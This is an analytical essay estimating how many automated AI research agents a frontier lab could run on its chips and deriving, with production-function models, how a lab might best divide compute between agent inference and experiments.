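A rough conversion into dollars slightly favours the reading that Anthropic's 12% figure includes experiments. Anthropic's R&D compute cost at least $170 million a week in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it would have averaged about $500 million a week if two-thirds of the compute bill went to research. Twelve per cent of those amounts is $20 million to $60 million a week. The estimates for OpenAI's researcher inference in August, using the minimum and lognormal means, are only about $2 million to $7 million a week. If Anthropic's figure covers both inference and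 experiments, in the same proportion as in *Athanor*, its researcher inference cost about $1.3 million to $4 million a week, which is similar to OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, because the two companies may use agents quite differently and the *Athanor* proportion comes from one small campaign.

Anthropic's measure of how much research AI leads is also inconclusive. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. If "AI-driven" compute means compute for the same kind of work, then 12% of compute supported up to 26% of the work, and the tasks Claude led would have needed less compute than average. But Anthropic measured compute during a week in July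 and work in August, and Claude's share was rising so quickly that it may have been much lower that week.

The 6% for safety is based on the purpose of the research, and the 12% on who drives the work. Compute used by an agent working on a safety problem could count towards both, so the two shares can't simply be added. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, which makes 6% a poor measure of the company's overall effort on safety.

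A single week may not be typical for either share, because large training runs start and stop. If a final training run held 30% of Anthropic's research compute that week, AI-driven work took 17% of the rest. In a week without such a run, the same agents and experiments could have made up a noticeably larger share of the compute in use.

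## How many automated researchers could one lab run?

In August 2026, OpenAI had roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work in its research organisation. The company's chips could run far more. The number they could run is roughly the operations they perform each second divided by the operations one copy of the model needs each second.

### The basic estimate

A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the active parameters are the ones in use. This gives

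copies = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a lab sets aside 100,000 H100-equivalents for researcher inference, about 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 10% utilisation, together they perform 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a copy that writes 50 tokens per second needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per second. The lab could therefore run about 500,000 copies, or five per chip.

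The inputs are uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* applies similar reasoning to GPT-5, using ranges of 50 to 300 billion active parameters and 5 to 30% utilisation. Those two ranges alone allow a 36-fold difference in the number of copies. The estimate also depends on which peak rate is used. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but the 8-bit rate that Epoch AI uses for H100-equivalents is twice as high. Using that rate would double the estimate only if utilisation stayed at 10%.

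The formula counts copies, but a copy doesn't do the same amount of work in a day as a human researcher. Epoch AI converts tokens into human workdays in two ways. The first is based on how fast people think, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second is based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour. It used between 100,000 and 1 million, or 0.8 to 8 million per workday. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second without a break produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which is 18 workdays by the first conversion and half a workday to five by the second. The second is the better guide because it comes from finished tasks. Epoch AI combined the two and estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers" on 480,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks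 that the AI can already do.

### Reading, memory and batching

The basic estimate counts only the tokens an agent writes, but agents read far more than they write. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on different chips. In runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

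Most of that input is the session's own history, which the model has already processed. Providers keep the results in a key-value cache, so the model only has to process what is new. In one test on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, the cache supplied about 92% of the input. The rest comes to roughly 6,700 tokens per request, or 16 for every token written. (The figures are medians, so the ratio is approximate.)

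A chip can process many input tokens at once but must write output tokens one after another, so reading uses more of its arithmetic capacity. If utilisation is 40% for reading and 10% for writing, reading 16 tokens takes as much chip time as writing four. If the model reads 16 tokens for each one it writes, each written token takes five times as much chip time as in the basic estimate, and the chips can run 100,000 copies instead of 500,000. Without the cache, the model would reread all 88,000 tokens for every request, and the same chips could run only about 9,000 copies.

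The cache shares memory with the model's weights. The eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of context, or 112,000 for each of the 384 agents in the test. Nvidia's older B200 has two-thirds as much memory but could hold only about half as many tokens, 22 million, presumably because the weights take up the same space on both. When the cache is full, the operator has to move contexts to slower memory or have the model read them again.

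The model's design affects how many agents fit even more than the chip does. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the model needs only about 2% as much cache as an established design. With the established design, the eight B300s would have had room for about eight agents instead of 384.

Memory also limits how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity can be used. Each time a chip reloads the model's weights, it can write one token for every agent in the batch, so larger batches spend less loading time per token. The 10% utilisation in the basic estimate therefore depends on a large batch, which needs enough memory to hold every agent's context.

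### Agents per chip in practice

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that captures reading, memory and batching together. It replays coding sessions and adds agents until the system can no longer meet a target speed. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 GPU running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 57.5 agents, and an older H200 supported 1.4, when three-quarters of requests had to get at least 30 tokens per second.

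Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent and the GB200, a close relative of the GB300, as 2.53. If the GB300 counts the same as the GB200, one H100-equivalent supports about 23 agents on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200. The basic formula, using the 49 billion active parameters listed in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, gives 34 for both chips, which is a little too high for the GB300 and far too high for the H200. The true gap between the chips may be smaller, because NVIDIA tuned its own GB300 system while Artificial Analysis set up the H200.

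If the number of agents falls in proportion to model size and speed, these results imply that 100,000 H100-equivalents of GB300s could run about 330,000 copies of the 200-billion-parameter model, and the same amount of compute in H200s could run about 21,000. Both figures would be lower for long sessions, because the requests in this benchmark average only 27,000 tokens of input.

### Waiting, subagents and discarded attempts

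Simulated agents in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* wait about one second for a typical tool call, but research agents can wait for hours. Agents in Zhou and colleagues' *Athanor* campaign spent 87% of their time waiting. At that rate, only 13% of agents would be active at a time, so chips that can run 100,000 copies at once could support about 770,000 agents.

Waiting agents' contexts still have to be stored. About 40,000 B300s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents, could hold 1.9 million contexts if they were as compact as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but only 38,000 with the established design. Slower memory can hold some of the contexts that don't fit.

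One researcher may also need several copies of the model. Subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, appear in 44% of the sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*. Starting one takes a lot of compute because its context is fresh, with little or nothing in the cache. If each researcher has one subagent running on average, the number of researchers is half the total number of agents.

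Some work also fails. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. If the lab retries failed tasks and failed attempts use as much compute as successful ones, each success takes the compute of about 2.2 attempts.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | Every copy writes 50 tokens per second without a break | 500,000 copies |
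| Reading | 16 tokens read per token written, at four times the utilisation | 100,000 copies |
| Waiting | Agents wait 87% of the time | 770,000 agents |
| Subagents | One helper per researcher on average | 385,000 researchers |
| Discarded attempts | 46% of attempts succeed | Output of about 177,000 researchers who never fail |

The waiting time affects the result most. If agents waited only 10% of the time, the last row would be about 26,000. Either number is much larger than the research staff of any AI lab, but the agents would be doing tasks they fail more than half the time.

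### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

A lab can also choose how fast its copies run. At moderate speeds, the number of copies it can run is roughly inversely proportional to their speed. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, reports that a GB300 system supports 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each. NVIDIA gives a figure of 61,400 at 30 tokens per second. Making each agent 50% faster therefore reduces the number of agents by a third, while total output stays at about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt.

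Very high speeds require much more compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) calculates extreme cases for *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional leading AI company. It assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters and 1,000 specialised inference chips, each as powerful as 100 H100s. The model's weights take up 5 terabytes, and each copy's context of 20,000 tokens takes up 25 gigabytes.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip and fills the remaining memory with the contexts of 440 copies. For each token, the chip must load 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of contexts. It can load 720 terabytes per second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

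The company instead makes the copies fast by spreading the model over ten chips and running only ten copies on them. Together, the chips load 7,200 terabytes per second. They need to load about 5.3 terabytes for all ten copies to write one token each, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second.

Dean expected the company to choose a middle option of 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. This would be possible if the chips were split into groups of four, with each group serving 300 copies.

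| Arrangement on 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 copies on each chip | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 300 copies on each group of four chips | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 copies on each group of ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The middle arrangement is five times as fast as the first, with only an eighth less total output. The last is six times as fast as the middle one, but its total output is more than nine-tenths lower because so few copies share each loading of the weights.

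Newer hardware needs less power to generate tokens at high speed. NVIDIA reports that, in the best case, its Vera Rubin system delivers 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 at 160 tokens per second per user.

How much speed matters depends on the work. A thousand slow copies do little to get a long piece of code finished today if each step depends on the one before. But when agents mostly wait for experiments, faster copies barely help. In *Athanor*, even infinitely fast agents would have saved only about 13% of the time. Dean expected companies to prioritize speed more in 2028, as extra copies of the model became less useful.

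### AI 2027's inputs against the evidence from 2026

The 300,000 copies were a forecast for the first quarter of 2027, made in April 2025. Dean assumed that the leading company would use 6% of its compute to run them. By the last quarter of 2027, the forecast reaches 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, partly because the same ability would fit into a smaller model. (The forecast's summary has a higher figure, about a million copies at 500 words per second.)

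| Input | Dean's assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's fleet | 1 million H100-equivalents on average in 2025, 4 million in 2026, 7 million in early 2027 | OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025 |
| Compute spending in 2026 | $30 billion | OpenAI planned about $50 billion |
| Model size | 10 trillion parameters, all active or equivalent | Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters |
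| Context per copy | 20,000 tokens | Median input of 88,000 tokens per request in *AgentX* |
| Speed | 230 tokens per second | Artificial Analysis' fastest tier for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 180 |

The fleet forecast has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and another quadrupling would bring it to 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. OpenAI is paying more for this computing power than Dean expected. Anthropic's spending has also passed the forecast's $30 billion, and Epoch AI puts its third-quarter spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

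The model size looks far too high. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion active ones, about a hundredth of Dean's figure. Leading American labs don't publish the sizes of their models, but Quilici and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 have total parameter counts in the same range as Kimi K3's.

A second problem, unlike the first, suggests that Dean's estimate is too high. He calculated speed from memory bandwidth alone, without checking whether the chips could do the arithmetic fast enough. At 230 tokens per second, 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. The 400,000 H100-equivalents set aside for them can perform 4 × 10²⁰ per second with 16-bit numbers. Even if 4-bit arithmetic were four times as fast, the copies would need 86% utilisation, nearly three times the highest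 utilisation in Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.

The two errors roughly offset each other. With the basic formula's 16-bit peak and 10% utilisation, 400,000 H100-equivalents could run only about 9,000 copies of Dean's model at 230 tokens per second. They could run about 840,000 copies of a model with Kimi K3's active parameters, before allowing for reading. So 300,000 is still plausible for early 2027, though not for the reasons behind the forecast. Longer contexts or a leading model much larger than Kimi K3 would lower the number.

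### Experiment chips per researcher

In the basic estimate, 100,000 chips run 500,000 copies. If the lab has another 350,000 chips for experiments, each copy gets 0.7 of a chip, or about 17 chip-hours a day.

Human researchers have had much more compute each. Dean guessed that OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024 and assumed it had 1,000 employees, which gives ten H100s per employee. Ai2 has at least 13 GPUs per researcher. OpenAI may have had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025, or 450 to 900 per person if 1,000 to 2,000 people shared them. This range is an upper limit on compute for experiments, since not all R&D compute goes to them.

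Comparing headcounts can mislead when copies run at different speeds. Under Dean's assumptions for early 2027, each of the 300,000 copies has about 3.3 H100-equivalents for experiments, nearly five times as many as in the basic estimate. Those copies also generate tokens 4.6 times as fast, so the experiment compute per token is almost exactly the same in both cases.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio in a thought experiment. One company has 4,000 human researchers and 10 million H100s for a year, or 2,500 per person. Another has 200,000 AI researchers and 200,000 H100s, or one each, for 50 years. Both use 10 million chip-years. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how much conditions in an automated lab could differ from those in which people developed today's research methods.

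With 0.7 of a chip, an agent can still answer useful questions by running small experiments. The optimizer comparison that Pakhomov and colleagues set needed 15.4 GPU-hours with a careful plan, which would take the agent 22 hours. A median test in *MLE Agents*, at up to 227 chip-hours, would take almost two weeks. The 104-hour *Athanor* campaign would have taken 46 days.

Over a month, 0.7 of a chip provides about 500 chip-hours, or 5 × 10²⁰ operations at 30% utilisation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this is enough to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens. An agent could use such a model to find bugs, compare data mixtures or discard a bad training method. GPT-4o's final training run used roughly 40,000 times as much compute.

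Researchers disagree about whether results at this scale carry over to large models. Some of the AI researchers interviewed for *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* doubted that many small experiments could replace large ones, because some new algorithms work only at large scale. The discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* quotes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that some changes help small models but hurt large ones. One participant in that discussion asks whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which may have been too weak to show any benefit.

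Others in the discussion point out that mixtures of experts and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments much smaller than today's and still work. The compute available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. If small experiments stopped being informative once they were a fixed factor smaller than the largest models, most of the early work should be useless by now. This is a good argument against a strict cutoff, but a lab might still have to check every promising idea again at larger scale.

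Copies would have to pool their chips for those checks. One participant guesses that labs usually test a new training algorithm with at least a hundredth of the compute of the final run. For a final run of 10²⁸ operations, one such test would occupy all 350,000 experiment chips for 11 days at 30% utilisation. Another participant suggests that the lab could instead aim its research at a smaller final run of 10²⁵ operations. It could then run 1,000 tests, each a hundredth the size of that run, in the same 11 days, which is still only one test for every 500 copies.

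## What division between researchers and experiments would produce the most progress?

A lab that can run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers may do better with fewer of them and more chips for experiments. Suppose the lab has a fixed budget of C chips for the two uses together. It gives K chips to researcher inference and the remaining C − K to experiments, and it wants the fastest possible progress in its algorithms. (Final training runs, data generation and serving have their own chips.)

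A lab makes the most progress when an extra chip would help equally whether it ran agents or experiments. If the chip would help more by running agents, the lab should move chips from experiments to agents until the two gains are equal. Each move adds less progress than the one before, because more agents have to share fewer chips for testing their ideas.

### The simplest case

Turning the rule into a number takes a formula for how progress depends on both inputs. The simplest common choice is the one economists call Cobb-Douglas:

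progress = labour^a × experiments^(1−a)

The exponent *a* is the weight of labour and lies between 0 and 1. Increasing labour by 1% raises progress by about *a*%, increasing experiment compute by 1% raises it by about (1 − *a*)%, and doubling both doubles progress. The formula's elasticity of substitution is exactly 1.

Now suppose that AI does all the research labour, so labour is proportional to K. One more chip for agents then raises progress by a fraction a/K, and one more chip for experiments raises it by (1 − a)/(C − K). Setting the two equal gives

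K/C = a

The best share of compute for researchers equals the weight of labour in the formula. Inference efficiency doesn't affect this share, because in this formula more productive chips raise progress by the same proportion at every division.

If the weight on agents is 0.55 and a lab runs them on only 10 of its 100 chips, moving one more chip from experiments to agents raises progress by about 5.5% and lowers it by 0.5%. Progress is highest with 55 chips for agents and 45 for experiments, where a chip adds 1% in either use. Giving agents between 40% and 70% of the chips still produces at least 95% of the maximum progress, but giving them 10% produces only 53%.

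*Compute Allocation for AI Discovery and Search* (Rybin, 2026) uses public data on chess engines such as Stockfish to measure the returns to different uses of compute. Doubling the compute for training adds about 26 points to an engine's Elo rating, compared with 110 for thinking during a game and 3 for exact methods such as endgame tables. The best shares are proportional to those gains, roughly 18%, 80% and 2%. An engine trains once but divides its thinking compute among many games, so if it will play 100 games, training should get about 22 times as much compute as the thinking in any one of them.

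### Estimates of the weight of labour

Nobody has measured the exponents for a frontier lab. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that progress in algorithms is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With those exponents, progress would be fastest if automated researchers got 55% of the compute. Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 "somewhat plausible", in either order, so the best share for researchers could be between 30% and 70%.

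Greenblatt doesn't derive a share of chips from these exponents, and doing so needs care because labour in the formula means the speed at which every employee works. If everyone at the company worked four times as fast, progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, and extra chips mostly add copies of the automated researchers rather than making each one faster. Greenblatt also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

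A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team implied a lower weight. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes the researcher's guess that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Ten to the power of 0.7 is about five, so compute gets an exponent of 0.7 and labour gets the remaining 0.3. The remark was offhand, and some of the extra compute would presumably have gone to larger training runs instead of experiments.

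Labs' spending on people and chips is further evidence of how much weight to give labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that a lab minimises the cost of a given amount of research. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, such a lab spends on labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a weight of about 0.33 on labour.

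The inference fails if labs can't hire as many good researchers as they want at the going wage. A forum commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its GPUs only 1.18-fold, which implies a weight on researchers of about 0.7. The commenter also put wages at 0.28 of spending on research compute, which implies a weight of 0.22. If both guesses are right, Anthropic's division between people and chips was far from the best, probably because the people it wanted were scarce. Spending on human researchers is therefore a weak guide to the value of automated ones, which a lab can copy.

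### When copies duplicate each other's work

Half a million copies of one model will often have the same idea. Suppose that their effective labour is the number of copies raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, four times as many copies do only twice as much useful work. Progress is then proportional to K^(λa) × (C − K)^(1−a), and equal gains from the last chip require

K/C = λa ÷ (λa + 1 − a)

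With a = 0.55 and λ = 0.5, the best share of compute for agents is 0.275 ÷ 0.725, or 38%. Duplication lowers it from 55% because each additional chip running agents adds less than it would if every copy worked on something different.

| Weight of labour, a | Best share at λ = 1 | Best share at λ = 0.5 | Best share at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 38% | 27% |
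| 0.7 | 70% | 54% | 41% |

The result depends on what the duplication penalty, λ, applies to. Whitfill and Wu apply it to labour and research compute combined. Duplication then slows progress but doesn't change the best division, because the division that produces the most research effort also produces the most progress.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model also applies λ to total research output. The only compute in the model is inference for the automated researchers, which the lab spreads over the tasks that AI can perform. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute between inference and experiments to future research.

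Experiments can also be less valuable when run in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that a longer series of experiments lets a researcher learn from each result before designing the next, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments per round. If adding experiment chips carried the same penalty as adding copies, the two penalties would cancel and the best share would return to *a*.

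A lab can also avoid some duplication by running its agents for longer instead of running more of them. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, works out the best combination of parallel work N and running time t when the compute budget fixes their product. In its formula, performance rises with log(βN + 1) × log(γt + 1), where β and γ are constants. Both N and t should then grow with the square root of the budget, so a lab with four times the compute should double its parallel work and run it for twice as long.

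### A test with one researcher and one chip

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much extra researcher inference helps when experiment compute stays fixed. They wrote eight AI research tasks and allowed each attempt 40 hours of computing on a single H100. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. The model's tokens didn't count towards the 40 hours, so it could use any number of them within a limit of 120 hours of real time.

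The main measure is a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 matches the best human expert's score with half the GPU time. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. In another version, the model had to keep working during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks compared, this version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary maximum setting, but its total cost was 53% higher.

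In the transcripts, the model that had to keep thinking often predicted an experiment's numerical result before running it, set conditions for stopping it early, and searched the literature more widely. This may explain how thinking replaced GPU time, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run an experiment to find it.

The lab could instead have run the ordinary version for longer. Reaching the same scores would have taken about 38% more GPU time and 38% more tokens, which would have raised the total cost at list prices by about 38% instead of 53%.

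The two options are about even at a lab's own costs. The reported averages imply that a run cost roughly $262 at the maximum setting and $400 with the extra thinking. GPU time accounted for $100 of each, so token spending rose from $162 to $300. If tokens cost the lab 40% of list price and a GPU-hour costs $2, the total rises 38%, from about $145 to $200. The same figures imply a labour weight of about 0.52, since (300 ÷ 162)^0.52 is 1.38.

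This is close to Greenblatt's 0.55, but the agreement may be luck. The 95% interval for the 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which is compatible with no gain and with any weight between 0 and 1. The test also covers only one agent thinking harder on small problems, so it does not measure duplication among thousands of copies. A lab that repeated it with larger experiments and many agents would know much better whether to use its next chip for researchers or experiments.

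### Scenario and expert figures

Forecasters have expected labs to give automated researchers a much smaller share than 55%. In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 5 to 10% of its compute to run automated researchers and 35% for their experiments. A forum participant expected a lab to use at least five times as much compute for experiments as for inference, and possibly far more.

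If each of these divisions were the best one, the formulas above would give the weight of labour that would make it best. Without duplication, that weight equals the researchers' share of the compute divided between them and their experiments.

| Forecast | Researchers : experiments | Researchers' share, and weight of labour at λ = 1 | Weight of labour at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, 2026 | 4 : 6 | 40% | 0.57 |
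| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 6 : 14 | 30% | 0.46 |
| Dean, last quarter of 2027 | 6 : 35 | 15% | 0.26 |
| Forum participant | 1 : 5 or less | 17% or less | 0.29 or less |

Neither forecaster worked out which division would produce the most progress, and Dean describes the usage figures as a best guess, not an informed forecast. There is also little data to check them against. Cunningham and colleagues found none on how much of a lab's R&D spending goes to researcher inference, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's figure of 12% for AI-driven R&D includes experiments.

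### Why the forecasts fall below 55%

Duplication alone is unlikely to explain Dean's 15%. For the best share to fall from 55% to 15%, λ would have to be about 0.14, which means that doubling the number of copies would add only 10% to their effective labour. A smaller weight of labour combined with moderate duplication is a better explanation. The best share is 15% if a = 0.3, the bottom of Greenblatt's range, and λ = 0.4.

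The two sets of figures also cover very different amounts of labour. Greenblatt's exponents are for a company whose employees become up to about 30 times as fast. By the end of 2027, the copies in Dean's forecast are far more numerous and capable than any human research staff. With so much labour, another copy could easily be worth less than the exponent of 0.55 implies. Redwood Research acknowledges that the relationship may be quite different once an input has grown by orders of magnitude.

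Dean's reasoning supports the same conclusion. The share for running researchers stays at 6% throughout 2027 because a larger one would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. The share for experiments meanwhile rises from 14% to 35%. The simplest formula can't produce this pattern with any single value of a, because it gives the same division however good the agents become. The forecast makes more sense if researchers and experiments mostly need each other, although Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ disagree on whether they do.

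The forum participant calculated that giving each researcher 2,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour costs $35 million a year, far more than the inference for an automated researcher. This is true, but the participant treated the number of GPUs per researcher as fixed, and the lab has to choose that number. A lab that ran many more agents on the same chips would have to give each agent far fewer GPUs.

Human researchers are a further reason for a low share, though mainly in the years before full automation. Suppose people supply as much labour as agents would if they ran on a fraction h of the whole budget, and that the two kinds of labour are interchangeable. The best share for researcher inference then falls to

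K/C = a − (1 − a)h

With a = 0.55 and h = 0.5, the best share of compute for agents is about 33%. When h reaches 1.22, the lab shouldn't spend any chips on agents, because its employees already supply more labour than the experiments can use well. The estimate that researcher inference took only 1 or 2% of OpenAI's research compute in August 2026 therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI was running too few agents, since people still directed most of the research. This argument applies much less to late 2027 in Dean's forecast, when human labour hardly matters.

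A lab that can't tell which forecast is right can still avoid a large mistake by choosing a split between the two extremes. Suppose the true weight on researchers, after allowing for duplication, is either 0.55 or 0.15. If the lab gives researchers 15% of its compute and the weight is 0.55, it makes 65% of the progress it would have made with the best split. If it gives them 55% and the weight is 0.15, it makes 71%. If it gives them 35%, it makes at least 90% in both cases.

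### Theory, small experiments and pre-training

The best division differs greatly between kinds of research, so a single share for a whole lab can be misleading. In mathematical theory, an agent mostly needs to think and to have its proofs checked. Programs such as Lean, which Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses, can check the proofs with few of the chips that train models. The weight of labour is therefore close to 1, and nearly all the chips should run agents. The same is true of some safety work, such as writing arguments for why a system is safe or reading records of what agents did, but not of safety work that requires training large models.

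Rybin conjectures that every class of problem has its own best division, which stays the same as the budget grows, and has proved this for some highly simplified models of search. For other problems, the compute for exact methods might need to grow more slowly than the budget, so a division that works for a small project could be wrong for a large one.

Research that relies on small training runs is in the middle. In a version of the *TasteVal* tasks in which one agent both designed the experiments and wrote the code, Jaffe and Sherburn report an average of $101 in tokens and about $100 in GPU time per run. This even split isn't necessarily the best one. In early trials, a small change that made better use of cached text had cut the cost of the model that designs the experiments about fivefold without affecting its results. In Zhou and colleagues' *Athanor* campaign, which ran larger jobs,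 tokens were only 9% of the cost.

Pre-training research needs the most chips per idea, because some questions only have answers near the scale of the final run. Whitfill and Wu count the near-frontier experiments a lab can afford as

x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x expresses how far results carry over from smaller runs. If a lab has as much compute for research as for training, and a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, it can afford 1,000 experiments. If its training runs then grow tenfold and its research compute doesn't, it can afford 100.

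In the simplest formula, the best division doesn't depend on how much compute each experiment takes, just as it doesn't depend on inference efficiency. If experiments take more compute, the lab runs fewer of them at any given division, but the best division stays the same. The case for giving pre-training experiments a larger share of chips is that thinking is a poor replacement for them. An agent may be able to predict how a familiar change will affect a small model, but if an architecture behaves differently at large scale, someone has to train a large model to find out.

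The rule of equal returns also applies between kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where checking an idea takes little compute, as in making inference faster, and less where it takes a lot, as in designing architectures. Progress in the first kind of research has limited benefit if the second lags behind. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of a model's compute and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of its original level. Another tenfold improvement in the same process only lowers it to 50.5%.

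At that point the lab gains more from working on the neglected process, even though experiments on it need more chips. A hypothetical lab with 100 chips shows how this affects the overall division between researchers and experiments.

| Kind of research | Best share for agents | Chips at first | Of which for agents | Chips later | Of which for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 90% | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
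| Small training experiments | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Pre-training | 10% | 50 | 5 | 70 | 7 |
| Whole lab | | 100 | 34 | 100 | 26 |

When the lab moves 20 chips from small training experiments to pre-training, the best share of its compute to give automated researchers falls from 34% to 26%, although the best division within each kind of research stays the same.

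## Does cheaper inference make experiments the binding constraint?

In the simplest formula, the best share of compute for automated researchers stays the same however efficient inference becomes, but this only holds when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. In the hypothetical lab with 100 chips, where σ is zero, the best division was 10 chips for agents and 90 for experiments. If inference becomes ten times as efficient, one agent chip can prepare 90 experiments a day instead of nine, so the agents need only 1.1 chips. The lab moves the other 8.9 to experiments and completes 98.9 a day instead of 90, so making its researchers ten times as productive speeds up its progress by about 10%.

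A lab that could easily replace experiments with more thinking would do the opposite and move chips to the agents.

### A rule for any elasticity

Economists cover all these cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

progress = [a × (νK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × (C − K)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, K is the compute that runs researchers, C − K the compute for experiments, ν the inference efficiency and *a* the weight of labour. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas one. An extra researcher chip adds progress in proportion to a × ν^((σ−1)/σ) × K^(−1/σ), and an extra experiment chip in proportion to (1 − a) × (C − K)^(−1/σ). At the best division these are equal, which gives

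K ÷ (C − K) = (a ÷ (1 − a))^σ × ν^(σ−1)

When ν rises, each researcher chip supplies more labour, but each unit of labour is worth less because labour is more plentiful relative to experiments. If σ is below 1, the second effect is stronger and the lab should move chips to experiments. If σ is above 1, the first effect is stronger and the lab should move chips to researchers. At σ = 1, the effects cancel and the split should stay the same.

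Suppose a lab starts at an even split that is also the best one (a = 0.5 and ν = 1), and ν then rises tenfold.

| σ | Best share for researchers | Progress at the best division | Progress if the split stays even | Progress if researchers cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 | 91% | 5.5 times | 4.3 times | No limit |

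The limit of 4 at σ = 0.5 comes from two doublings. Unlimited labour would double the progress from experiments run on half the chips, and giving experiments the other half would double it again.

When compute is divided optimally, 1% more labour raises progress by 1% times the researchers' share of compute. With σ = 0.5 and the tenfold gain, 1% more labour adds 0.24%, while 1% more experiment compute adds 0.76%. Experiments have become the binding constraint, although more labour still helps. A lab that kept its even split would be much shorter of experiment compute, because an extra chip would add ten times as much progress running experiments as running agents.

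The limit depends on the starting division as well as on σ. For σ below 1, free researchers can raise progress by at most

(1 ÷ experiments' share of compute)^(1/(1−σ))

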